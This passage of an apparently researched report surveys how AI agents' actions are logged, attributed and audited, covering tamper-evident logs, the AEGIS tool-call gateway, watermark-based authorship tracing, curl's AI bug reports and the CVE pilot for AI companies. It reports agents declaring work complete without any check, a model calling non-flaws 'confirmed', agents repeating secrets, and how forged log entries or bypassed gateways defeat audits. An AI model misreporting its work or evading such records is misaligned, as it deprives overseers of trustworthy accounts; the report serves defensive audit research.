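2. Val-2 also ran a test at six and never logged it, and the claim is false.

The log, its hashes and its signatures are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". If all test traffic had to pass through a gateway that val-2's team does not control, the gateway would have an entry at six only in the second case.

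Claims are therefore easier to refute than to support. One authenticated test at six is enough to contradict the company, but to support its claim, the auditor needs an independent record that would have captured any forbidden test.

The theory has some experimental support. Zhao and colleagues cite *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint by Dai, Yang and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

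An intruder who controls the logger and its key can also add false entries, such as a record of a callback that never arrived, with correct hashes and valid signatures. Bindschaedler and colleagues claim protection only for entries the logger wrote before the intruder took over. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* has a similar limit. It checks an agent's model and prompt using a report from the machine that runs the agent, and it cannot detect a false report if that machine is compromised.

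### Aegis, a checkpoint that also keeps a log

A company can reduce the number of unlogged events by sending every tool call through one checkpoint. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) built such a system in *AEGIS*. Software inside the agent's program intercepts each tool call and holds it while a separate gateway checks it. The gateway searches the call's contents for 22 patterns associated with attacks and applies the company's policies, then allows the call, blocks it or passes it to a person. The system records the decision in a hash-chained log and signs the entry with a key specific to that agent.

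In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues cite the Aegis tests as evidence that this kind of logging is practical. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, negligible next to the seconds a language model often takes to respond.

The perfect score is limited evidence of how well Aegis would catch real attacks. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of real ones, the score would be consistent with Aegis missing up to about 7%. The sample was not random, because Yuan and colleagues assembled it from published techniques, which a list of known patterns is most likely to catch. Nearly half of the attacks were SQL injections or prompt injections, and only two tried to send data out. Some of the people who built Aegis also wrote *Auditable Agents*, which lists the lack of independent replication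 among its limitations.

All six false alarms were legitimate database queries that contained an "or" condition. The false-alarm rate could be far higher for a validation agent, because it sends attack strings as part of its normal work. Aegis might well stop val-2 from testing pay-03 unless the company made an exception for that tool, but the exception would also cover a hijacked val-2.

Reconstructing an incident depends more on Aegis's log than on its blocking, but Yuan and colleagues did not report any attempts to tamper with the log. A call that bypasses the intercepting software leaves no entry. Nian and colleagues rate Aegis's tracing of responsibility as only partial, because it records the agent and session behind each call but not everyone who delegated the work. In the pay-03 case, Aegis could record the test traffic from the helper agent probe-7 without recording that val-2 had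 asked for it under the engineer's grant.

### Recovering authorship when the log is gone

Sometimes the auditor has no log, for example because someone pasted several agents' combined report into an email. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested *implicit execution tracing*, which hides each agent's identity in its choice of words.

Each agent has its own key. When the agent's model is about to choose a token, the key and the preceding token determine a slight push towards some tokens and away from others. One token reveals almost nothing, but the pushes add up over a passage. The auditor holds a list of all the keys and calculates, for each agent *a* and position *t*,

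*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) Σ *x*ⱼ(*a*)

where *x*ⱼ(*a*) measures how well token *j* fits agent *a*'s key, and the sum runs over the *w* tokens starting at *t*. The main tests used *w* = 64. The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that stretch, and a lasting change in the lead marks the point where another agent took over.

The results use four measures, which are easy to confuse:

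| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy | Share of tokens assigned to the agent that wrote them | 0.818 to 0.867 |
| Segment overlap | Tokens correctly assigned to an agent, divided by all tokens that it wrote or that the method assigned to it, averaged over the agents | 0.814 to 0.843 |
| Transition similarity | How closely the recovered pattern of which agent's text follows which matches the true pattern | 0.912 to 0.949 |
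| Failure attribution | Share of failed tasks in which an evaluator named the agent at fault, after the researchers had removed all names | 21.5% to 24.5% |

The first three rows come from teams of four to six agents. The last row uses different data and measures something different, so the table does not show that accuracy in identifying authors fell from 87% to 24%. With the names present, the same evaluators identified the agent at fault in only 33% to 54% of cases. Removing the names therefore reduced their successes by between a third and just over half.

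Without the hidden signals, the evaluators scored between 0% and 4.2%. That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because every agent in those transcripts had the same name and the evaluators had almost no information to work with. Two older watermarks, adapted to use a different key for each agent, are a better comparison for authorship. They assigned between 74% and 84% of tokens correctly, and the new method beat the better of the two by only 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the team.

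The method works only if someone sets it up in advance and the agents cooperate. It changes how the model picks tokens, which a company usually can't do with a closed model on a provider's servers. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the signal. Val-2's claim about pay-03 is a single sentence, much shorter than 64 tokens, so the method would suit long reports better than individual findings.

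### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

The failure-attribution scores rest on a benchmark called Who&When, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, with labels for the agent responsible and the decisive mistake. Nian, Cao and colleagues ran three automated methods on its logs in 2026. With the names and message boundaries intact and no hidden signals, the results were:

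| How the evaluator read the log | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 12.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| By repeatedly halving it | 44.1% | 24.0% |

The method that identified the right agent most often was the worst at finding the step where the failure occurred. An auditor relying on these answers would suspect the wrong agent almost half the time at best and look at the wrong step about three times in four. The evaluator was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, so current models would probably do considerably better. Even a correct label, however, identifies the cause of a failure, not who is accountable for it.

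Automated attribution is more useful for deciding what to read first. That could save a lot of time in an incident with hundreds of agents, such as the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

### A procedure for reconstruction

An auditor can combine these methods in six steps, although the experiments support some steps much better than others.

1. **Preserve the records.** The auditor copies the logs, the agents' memory and the files behind the hashes before anyone restarts a machine, then hashes the copies and stores those hashes elsewhere. The tampering tests support this step, but only for changes made after the copying. Speed matters because many tools keep a limited history. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 real coding-agent sessions and found that 48.1% of the data would fall outside a 2 MiB limit per session. Records from 16 sessions contained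 strings that looked like passwords or keys, so the auditor should also restrict access to the copies.

2. **Align the clocks.** Suppose val-2's machine sent a request at 02:14:08.0 and got the reply at 02:14:08.4, while pay-03 logged the exchange at 02:14:11.2. The midpoint on val-2's clock is 02:14:08.2, so pay-03's clock was about three seconds fast, give or take 0.2 seconds. Without this correction, pay-03's log would put the callback at 02:14:12, a second after val-2 finished its evidence record, and val-2 would seem to have invented it. A hash chain gives the order of entries within one log without any clock. None of these experiments tested alignment between machines, and Bindschaedler and colleagues avoided the problem by using a single recorder.

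3. **Link actions to credentials and outcomes.** The auditor matches signatures, token numbers and request numbers across the logs of val-2, the gateway and pay-03. Signed entries support this step as long as nobody stole the key and each agent has its own account. A request also has to be matched with its result. In the sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, 40 of 3,548 file changes (1.1%) were requests that never succeeded. Of 322 tasks that agents marked as complete after editing code, 186 had no test or other check between the edit and the claim.

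4. **Rebuild the delegation chain.** The auditor works back from probe-7 to val-2 and the engineer. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and asked who had delegated a destructive action. A search of dedicated delegation fields found exactly the right record, while a keyword search of a plain log returned 13 records, only one of them right. They wrote the questions themselves, and a plain log is an easy rival, but the result does favour recording delegation explicitly. Timing is a poor substitute. Khan and Kumar K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one reused files from the other, and a rule that looked for sessions within ten minutes of each other found only 6 of them.

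5. **Test rival accounts.** The auditor lists the possible explanations and works out which records each would leave. If val-2 tested pay-03 properly, the gateway should have the test traffic and the listener should have the correct random value. If a thief filed the finding with a copied token, there may be no traffic at all. If the listener counted a monitoring program's visit, there should be traffic but no correct value. When two explanations would leave the same surviving records, the proof by Zhao and colleagues applies and the auditor cannot choose between them. Automated failure attribution can suggest explanations, but its scores are too low to settle the matter.

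6. **Mark the gaps.** Zhao and colleagues give the invented example of an email that needed prior approval, where the approval server lost its log for that hour when the company moved its storage. The auditor should call the case undecidable and name the lost log, because an approval missing from the records may still have existed. Treating it as a violation could blame someone who followed the rules.

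Zhao and colleagues also propose, but have not run, a test of whether auditors can apply these verdicts. Researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some records, re-sign the shortened logs, and count the correct verdicts and false accusations. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete audit, from first record to final verdict, on any deployed system.

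## Measurements and surveys of agents in use

Evidence from everyday use is patchier than evidence from experiments, and most of the sources do not measure what an auditor would most like to know. Researchers have scanned the code of public agent projects and searched one developer's logs. The CVE Program has polled people who handle flaw reports, and some open-source maintainers have described the AI-written reports they receive.

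### Security flaws in six agent projects

Nian and colleagues wanted to show how far public agent software is from being auditable. They used their own tool, Agent Audit, which searches source code and settings for known kinds of weakness without running the program. It produced 617 findings in six open-source projects: OpenHands, SWE-agent, Gorilla, CodeAct, MLAgentBench and Generative Agents. Agent Audit rated 269 of these (44%) critical and gave 134 (22%) its highest confidence level. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it.

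The scan counted possible security flaws, and Nian and colleagues infer from these counts how auditable the projects are. They reason that nobody can trust the record of a tool's actions if it runs unchecked input, and that nobody can trace responsibility between agents that don't authenticate to one another. This reasoning is sensible only up to a point, because input checks don't determine what a tool logs. Val-2's exploit tool could pass unchecked text to a command line and still log every command in full, while a tool with perfect input checks might log nothing. Nian and colleagues define more direct measures, such as the share of relevant actions for which the whole chain of responsibility survives, but they did not apply them to the six projects. They describe the scan as proxy evidence.

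The raw count of 617 findings means little until someone has checked them for false positives. In a second scan, a later version of the tool produced 680 findings in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and then classified 615 of them as likely false positives. Nian and colleagues list 31 of the remaining 65 as confirmed and 34 as needing manual review. Reducing the 617 findings by the same proportion would leave about 59, but that isn't a fair estimate for the six projects, because most of OpenClaw's false alarms came from its deliberate choice to give extensions wide privileges.

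Two of the OpenClaw findings concern records more directly. One add-on included an instruction to edit a memory file that influences the agent's behaviour in later sessions. Another had the agent download a script from the internet and run it immediately, and nobody could use the add-on's recorded origins to trace the script's actions.

The scans covered only open-source software, and some of the six projects are research code. Commercial agents may have better records that outsiders can't see, or worse ones. Nian and colleagues also reviewed earlier research, which covered published designs rather than products, and found only two approaches with any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

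### Unverified work in one developer's sessions

Khan and Kumar K S measured whether a coding agent checked its work before handing it back, which is closer to measuring the quality of an agent's evidence. They studied all 45 Copilot agent sessions in VS Code whose transcripts they found on Khan's workstation, dating from 23 April to 5 October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent changed code in 893 episodes.

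A program searched 893 episodes for any check after the last change, such as a test, a build or a run of the altered code, and labelled 224 "unverified" because it found none. Khan examined 30 random episodes with each label and agreed with 25 of the "unverified" labels and 29 of the "verified" ones. At those error rates, about 187 of the 224 episodes (224 × 25/30) and about 22 of the other 669 (669 × 1/30) ended without a check, for a total of 209, or 23.4% of all episodes. Because the samples were small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17.1% to 35.7%.

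The result depends heavily on what counts as a check. An early version of the program gave 42.1%, partly because it missed builds and quick tests that only load the code. Formal tests made up 4.5% of the checks, and in 40.3% the agent ran what it had changed. Failed checks also counted, so the share of episodes that ended with a successful check may be well below 77%. The figure could also understate testing, because the developer may have tested some of the code by hand, which the transcripts would not show.

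All the work came from one developer using one product, and that developer also judged the labels. Nobody else can repeat the analysis on the same data, because the transcripts are private and contain secrets. Khan and Kumar K S call the study a pilot. They cite a benchmark study, AgentLens, in which 10.7% of successful runs by a different agent had missing checks, blind retries or repeated regressions. The two figures measure different things, but the AgentLens figure suggests that the behavior isn't limited to one workstation.

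The nearest equivalent in security is an agent that reports "patched" without rerunning the exploit. If a rule closes tickets based on that report, some flaws will stay open. An empty observations block in the evidence record would make the omission easy to spot.

### The CVE Program's forum

On 30 July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered, and hundreds answered a live poll. The largest group of respondents, 31%, mainly evaluated reports, assigned CVE numbers or coordinated disclosure.

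Most participants who wrote comments described a large rise in reports, in some cases tenfold or more, with more duplicates and false positives. Several noticed that obviously bad reports were disappearing and that reports now often looked professional even when they were wrong. Others thought recent reports had better proofs, a few found the useful share had grown, and a minority had seen no meaningful change. Researchers, who send reports, were generally happier with automation than the maintainers who receive them.

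The poll's organisers called it a "beta test" and plan a broader survey. The audience was self-selected, and people overwhelmed by AI-written reports had more reason than most to sign up. The published summary describes some themes as common or repeated but gives no counts. The organisers asked people to answer from direct experience and not from social media, which makes the answers slightly more reliable. The poll is therefore good evidence that many organisations have met these problems, but it doesn't measure what share of all organisations have.

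Speakers from NVIDIA and Broadcom said the quality of findings depends heavily on the software and instructions around the model, which fits the triage experiment by Tsegai and colleagues. Another NVIDIA speaker, Erick Galinkin, described submissions with fabricated evidence and inflated severity, and warned that automated triage can fail without a clear sign.

GitHub, the code-hosting site, had published more than 7,000 CVE entries in 2026 by August, when its representative Madison Ficorilli spoke at the DEF CON security conference. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Ficorilli said that the first four months of the year brought many inaccurate AI reports and that most later ones were valid. The flawed ones had become harder to recognise, though. Checking a convincing report can take so long that a maintainer may prefer to accept it and make the fix.

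Fixing a reported flaw without first settling whether it is exploitable often makes sense. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the CVE forum that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. About 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. But a fix for a flaw that does not exist can do harm, as one of the patches that Anthropic's scanner proposed for curl would have.

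### The curl project

Stenberg (2026) reports in *The pressure* that by May 2026 curl's maintainers were receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

The project had paid rewards for real vulnerabilities since April 2019. This bug bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments, but by 2025 false reports were swamping it. The project ended the rewards on 31 January 2026 and then changed its reporting arrangements several times:

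| Period | Where people reported flaws | What the project received |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | HackerOne, with rewards | More than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities |
| 2025 to January 2026 | HackerOne, with rewards | Less than 5% were real, and many were AI fabrications |
| February 2026 | GitHub, without rewards | Far fewer reports |
| March to June 2026 | HackerOne, without rewards | About double the 2025 rate, with 15–16% real by April |
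| July 2026 | Nowhere, because the maintainers took a break | Almost nothing |
| August to 25 October 2026 | HackerOne, without rewards | A heavy flow of mostly accurate reports |
| From 26 October 2026 | GitHub in public for minor flaws, HackerOne for serious ones | Mostly accurate but very long reports, all involving AI |

Stenberg credits better tools for the improvement. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he says that HackerOne did "basically nothing new" that could explain it, and that many projects on other platforms saw the same change. *High-Quality Chaos* adds a poll on the social network Mastodon, where people reported the trend at dozens of large projects, including Firefox and Django. Ending the rewards may have helped too, since it removed a reason to invent flaws. But it can't explain the later rise in volume, because those reports were unpaid.

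Other projects may have had a better 2025 than curl. In HackerOne's figures, curl's report volume rose sharply, while reports to comparable programmes, such as those for Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly. The 5% figure for curl is too pessimistic for open-source software in general.

Even within curl, the definition of a "real" report has shifted. The maintainers have been raising the threshold for the lowest severity level, so some reports that once counted as vulnerabilities now count as ordinary bugs. By the counts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the false-positive rate of Anthropic's scanner is 9% if an ordinary bug counts as a success and 89% if it doesn't. GitHub's "mostly valid" and curl's low confirmation rates could therefore describe reports of similar quality.

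An agent's claim that a finding is "confirmed" is no more reliable. In May, Anthropic's model Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers agreed with only one, which was of low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the last was an ordinary bug.

In September, though, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, a memory error that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. A project that had started ignoring Anthropic's findings after the disappointing list in May would have missed it. Projects can use a producer's track record to decide which reports to read first, but it is a poor reason to discard a report.

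Since late October, the maintainers have assessed claims of minor flaws in public, giving each one a visible label while they assess it. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites anyone to dispute the verdicts. Outsiders can use this record to calculate error rates, provided each report identifies what produced it. Anthropic's reports identify the scanner, but Stenberg doesn't think the company officially says which model it uses.

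Most of Stenberg's reporters are new to the project and many use pseudonyms. He writes of their age, employer and experience that "none of those things matter". He wants a reporting system in which every reporter has an account, which would let the project recognise returning reporters without knowing their real names. He also wants the power to ban abusive reporters, labels for counting bad AI reports, and optional limits based on an account's age. He suspects that the project will eventually need to rely more on reporters' reputations.

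### Exposed and shared credentials

The transcripts that Khan and Kumar K S studied also contained strings that looked like passwords or keys, in 1,326 records. Of these records, 44 were prompts from the developer and 1,282 were the agent's own messages and its inputs to tools, so the agent had apparently repeated secrets many times. The 208 most certain matches came from only five tokens.

Auditors would like logs to be kept longer, but that also means keeping the tokens copied into them, which is another reason to use tokens that expire within minutes.

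Exposed credentials were also the main problem in the OpenClaw scan, accounting for 58 of the 65 findings that remained after sorting. These findings included secrets written into the code, direct access to the Mac's password store and settings that let a program act as administrator without a password. Nian and colleagues explain that OpenClaw is designed to use the user's stored credentials, so it shares the drawback of agents that borrow a person's account.

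At the CVE forum, some participants listed "non-human identity" among the new problems from AI, and mentioned "tech debt" (shortcuts that someone will have to fix later) from managing agents' access. Their comments show that practitioners have encountered the problem, but not how common it is. To measure it, a survey would have to count the agents with no current owner and the credentials that several agents share, and time how long services take to refuse a revoked credential. Companies would probably undercount the first two because they would answer from their registers, and unregistered agents are the most likely to have no owner.

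### Prevalence and the effect of identification

The reports from GitHub, curl and the CVE forum are consistent enough to establish that AI-written flaw reports became much more common in 2026 and that checking them is a widespread burden. The evidence on agents' own records is much narrower, since it comes from one developer and a handful of open-source projects. It establishes that unverified work and leaked credentials occur in ordinary use, but not how often they occur among agents in general.

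None of these sources isolates the effect of identifying the producer. The CVE poll mainly covered workload and the programme's own processes. At curl, the rewards, the reporting platform and the AI tools all changed within a few months. The quality of reports improved without any new requirement to identify the producer, and most reporters remained unknown or pseudonymous. Such a requirement might still have saved the maintainers time or helped them find the serious flaws sooner, but curl's history doesn't show whether it would have.

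Researchers could run an experiment in which experienced reviewers assess the same set of reports, half of them with the agent, model and toolchain shown and half without, and compare the time they take and the mistakes they make. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 10% of real flaws without that information and 5% with it, the experiment would need about 430 real flaws in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Curl alone could not supply that many. Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust* counts 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026 by November.

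## Official rules and the CVE Program's trial with AI companies

Nobody has measured how much it helps to know which agent produced a flaw report, but official bodies have had to decide whom to hold responsible for one. The CVE Program has made the most concrete choice, in a pilot for AI companies whose models find flaws in other people's software. NIST, an international meeting in Singapore and the European Union have each approached the question differently, and they don't all hold the same party responsible.

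### How a flaw gets its number

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program has assigned standard identifiers to publicly known security flaws since 1999. For example, CVE-2026-4747 identifies a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an outsider run code on the machine. The research organisation MITRE helps run the Program under a federal contract, and the Program's only federal sponsor is CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, according to GovExec's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). CVE entries directly affect security decisions. In the pay-03 case, both the scanner's flag and val-2's test would depend on one.

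More than 530 CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, assign the numbers and publish the entries. They include software makers, research groups and national agencies, and each has an agreed scope. Organisations called Roots look after the quality of entries and help new authorities join. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is a Root with 20 authorities under it, 8 of which moved from MITRE.

A software maker's scope normally covers its own products, while a researcher's is wider. For example, according to the CVE Program's *Wiz Added as CVE Numbering Authority (CNA)* (2024), the security company Wiz may assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, and to flaws that it discovers or that others report to it if no other authority's scope covers them.

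### The pilot's rules

In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose branch at CISA helps oversee the CVE Program, said AI companies "should be better represented" in it (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits flaws on its own. By June, according to Epoch AI, the monthly number of high- and critical-severity entries was more than 3.5 times the record before that announcement. In August GovExec referred to a recently announced pilot for AI companies.

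The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* offers a researcher's role to frontier AI companies, the makers of the most capable models, because they may find flaws faster than the existing process can handle. The pilot has an initial six-month evaluation period and ends with a formal review of its outcomes, risks, workload and value to users of CVE entries. The Program may then continue, change, expand, extend or end it. The ordinary rules for numbering authorities apply throughout.

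Suppose a company in the pilot has an agent that finds a memory error in a small library for reading calendar files. Before the error gets a number, the company has to do the following:

1. **Validate the finding.** It needs reproducible evidence and validation by a human. It should check the severity where practical, classify the type of weakness, link to the library's repository and give the range of affected versions.
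2. **Check whose flaw it is.** If the library's maker is itself a numbering authority, or the Program's public list names that maker under another authority, the company may not assign a number.
3. **Read the library's security policy.** If the policy names a different authority, the company must work with that authority unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
4. **Contact the maker.** The company must explain that the maker can get a number through any authority it likes. If the maker isn't an authority and nobody else has published an entry after 72 hours, the company may assign a number and publish one itself.

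The company must also look for duplicates, and take unclear or disputed cases to its Root.

Seventy-two hours is short for a volunteer project. A company that writes at five on a Friday afternoon may publish at five on Monday, perhaps before the maintainer has opened the message. The rule permits publication then but doesn't require it, and other parts of the pilot favour waiting. Companies must notify makers before public disclosure and minimise the time that users are exposed to flaws with no fix. The pilot doesn't explain how to combine these duties. The sensible reading is that the 72-hour rule settles who may issue the CVE number, and that a company should hold back the details if no fix exists.

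The company must also use AI to judge whether a flaw is likely to matter in real installations. It must not assign a CVE number if outsiders could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no meaningful security relevance. This spares defenders many trivial entries. But if the model wrongly classifies the calendar library as never exposed to outsiders, no entry appears, and defenders have nothing to dispute. The Program does say that any publicly disclosed flaw meeting its criteria should get an entry whatever its severity, which helps only if somebody discloses the flaw.

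The pilot also recommends that companies use a language model to propose fixes and to attempt an SSVC analysis, a method for deciding how urgently to act on a flaw. It suggests prompts for the model. Some of the advice in an entry may therefore come from a model, and defenders may act on it without testing the flaw themselves.

### An organisation's name on the entry

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* define a numbering authority as an organisation, and the pilot keeps to that definition. It admits the AI company and gives its agents no standing of their own. Nor does it require the company to state which model or toolchain found a flaw. Measured against the evidence record for pay-03, the requirements look like this:

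| Part of the evidence record | What the pilot requires |
|---|---|
| Finding | Type of weakness, product, affected versions, and severity checks where practical |
| Agent | Nothing |
| Model | Nothing |
| Tools and prompts | Nothing |
| Inputs and observations | Reproducible evidence, in no specified form |
| Human check | Required, with no rule on who does it or how |
| Signature and outside timestamp | Nothing |

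The gaps matter less here than they would for val-2's findings, because a person must validate each flaw before it gets a CVE number. The company's severity rating and its view of who is exposed are harder to reproduce, and the entry's required contents don't help readers judge how far to rely on them.

### Anthropic's admission and its published figures

The Program made Anthropic a numbering authority on 28 July 2026, two days before its forum on AI-found flaws. Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, says the role covers flaws in software, services and open-source projects that Anthropic itself develops, maintains or distributes, which is the ordinary scope for a software maker. If this second-hand account is right, the July admission does not allow Anthropic to number a flaw that its models find in FreeBSD, and it is separate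 from the researcher's role in the pilot. A scope limited to Anthropic's own products doesn't support Callahan's view that the admission is a turning point in how people find flaws. The pilot document names no participants, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic or any other AI company has the wider role.

If the six months began around the time of the announcement, the formal review is due early in 2027. The closest thing to a result so far is a public dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software. It covers the company's whole bug-finding effort, and its figures don't measure how well the pilot's rules work.

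| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after the firms' review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| CVE numbers issued | 230 |

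Human validation is the slow step. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed. Less than four weeks later, the number of candidates had grown by roughly 9,000 and the number reviewed by a few hundred. If each of the 31,590 candidates that the firms had not reviewed took an hour to check, one full-time reviewer would need about 16 years.

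The 94.2% figure also uses a more generous measure than curl's, because it counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't think it's worth fixing. Anthropic acknowledges this and considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

About 63% of the reports went to maintainers without the outside firms' check, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives. Some went unchecked because maintainers had asked for them that way. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* now offers this as a regular service, sending reports straight from the model to projects that sign up. Under the pilot, a person would still have to validate such a finding before a company could assign it a CVE number.

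Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* goes further than the pilot by committing Anthropic to label every report that originates from AI. It also gives makers far more than 72 hours, with a current disclosure deadline of 90 days. For flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, the deadline will normally be 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or sooner if a patch comes out.

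The dashboard gives each finding its own identifier, which helps readers avoid counting a finding twice when it has two CVE numbers. Two CVE entries for FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, carry the same Anthropic identifier, and at least three other findings also have two CVE numbers each. The programme uses several models, and the published entries don't show which one was used. Before the dashboard took its present form, even the company's share was hard to establish. In an early count, VulnCheck found 75 CVE entries that mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 40 credited its researchers and only one explicitly credited Project Glasswing, the effort built around Mythos Preview.

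Anthropic also publishes a ledger with a hash of each finding's details, which held 7,349 hashes by 2 November. Withdrawn entries stay on the list with their hashes. This works much like registering a record's hash with a transparency service, except that Anthropic keeps the ledger itself. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. To prove when Anthropic knew about a flaw, an outsider would therefore need a copy of the ledger saved at that time.

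### NIST's project on agent identity

The NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues covers agents inside companies and, at this stage, consists mostly of questions. NIST asks, for example, which facts an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should last longer than one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware or software. It also asks about managing agents' keys, ensuring *non-repudiation* (that a party cannot credibly deny an action it took), and tracing an agent's action back to a human's authorisation.

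Security agents are one of three possible use cases, and Booth and colleagues note that the sensitivity of security data raises the risk. Val-2 would fit this case well. The project would also track the origin of an agent's prompts and input data, which would cover the inputs row of an evidence record.

The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, although later phases may include them. It therefore does not cover an unknown agent that reports a flaw to curl. The CVE pilot covers reports that cross company boundaries, but only those from a few large AI companies, and it identifies only the company. Most of the agents whose reports reach open-source maintainers fall outside both efforts.

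NIST took comments from 5 February to 2 April. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses. Kotz describes one submission in which two industry coalitions argued that when an agent fails, the organisation must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility. The coalitions asked for logs that clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did.

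In August, two members of the project, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, drew on the comments in NIST's *Back to the Future*. They write that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. They criticise letting agents use a person's account or a long-lived key, and recommend short-lived credentials and existing standards, including SPIFFE and OAuth. Consumers' agents are a harder case because a company has little control over them and may not be able to tell an agent from its user.

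Fisher and Galluzzo's most useful warning is that people who get too many approval requests start to click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding someone with login prompts until one is approved. An approval given this way doesn't show that anyone accepted responsibility. The warning is about access requests, but a reviewer facing thousands of well-written flaw reports could fall into the same habit and formally meet the pilot's requirement of human validation without checking the reports.

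NIST plans more articles, an online resource hub and formal publications. In November the demonstration project was still at the planning stage, according to the summary of a conference talk by Galluzzo. The work so far mainly covers what an agent may access and has not settled how a company should record which model and tools produced a finding.

### Principles from the Singapore meeting

In May 2026, Singapore hosted an international exchange on AI safety that led to ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. The contributors drew on research, governance frameworks in several countries and the practices of leading AI developers. Two of the principles, traceable identity and auditability, directly concern records. Traceable identity would require val-2 to have a name that leads to a known configuration and owner, and auditability would require records good enough to establish what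 it did on the night it tested pay-03. Others, such as interruptibility and human oversight, concern people's ability to stop and supervise an agent.

The principles spread responsibility across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, on the grounds that none of them can make an agent reliable and secure alone. In the pay-03 case, for example, only the model's developer knows whether it changed the model last week. The company that deploys val-2 chooses its prompts, tools and permissions. A cloud platform may control the machine and the logs that show which program ran there, and volunteers may maintain the exploit library.

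When responsibility is shared and val-2 reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the developer can blame the company's prompts and the company can blame the model. An outsider can settle the dispute only as far as the records allow, and each party holds only some of them. The principles are voluntary, and the contributors accept that practice is least mature for groups of agents and the supply chains behind them, where such disputes are most likely.

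Guidance from CISA and partner agencies also recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges, according to Enterprise Security Tech. Surace, a commentator quoted there, wants each agent to have a human owner who signs off on what it can do, which systems it can access and which risks it may take. That would make one person answerable, which the Singapore principles do not do by themselves.

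### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot when a system could cause harm or has changed substantially, and support monitoring after it goes into use. The *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it, must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

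For most high-risk systems, the Act states what the logs are for but does not specify the exact fields. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A similar rule for security agents would cover much of the pay-03 evidence record, but not the model's version.

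High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The second is AI for listed sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. Val-2 almost certainly belongs to neither group. Under the Act's preamble, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. An agent that also controlled equipment in a power network might be covered.

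These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

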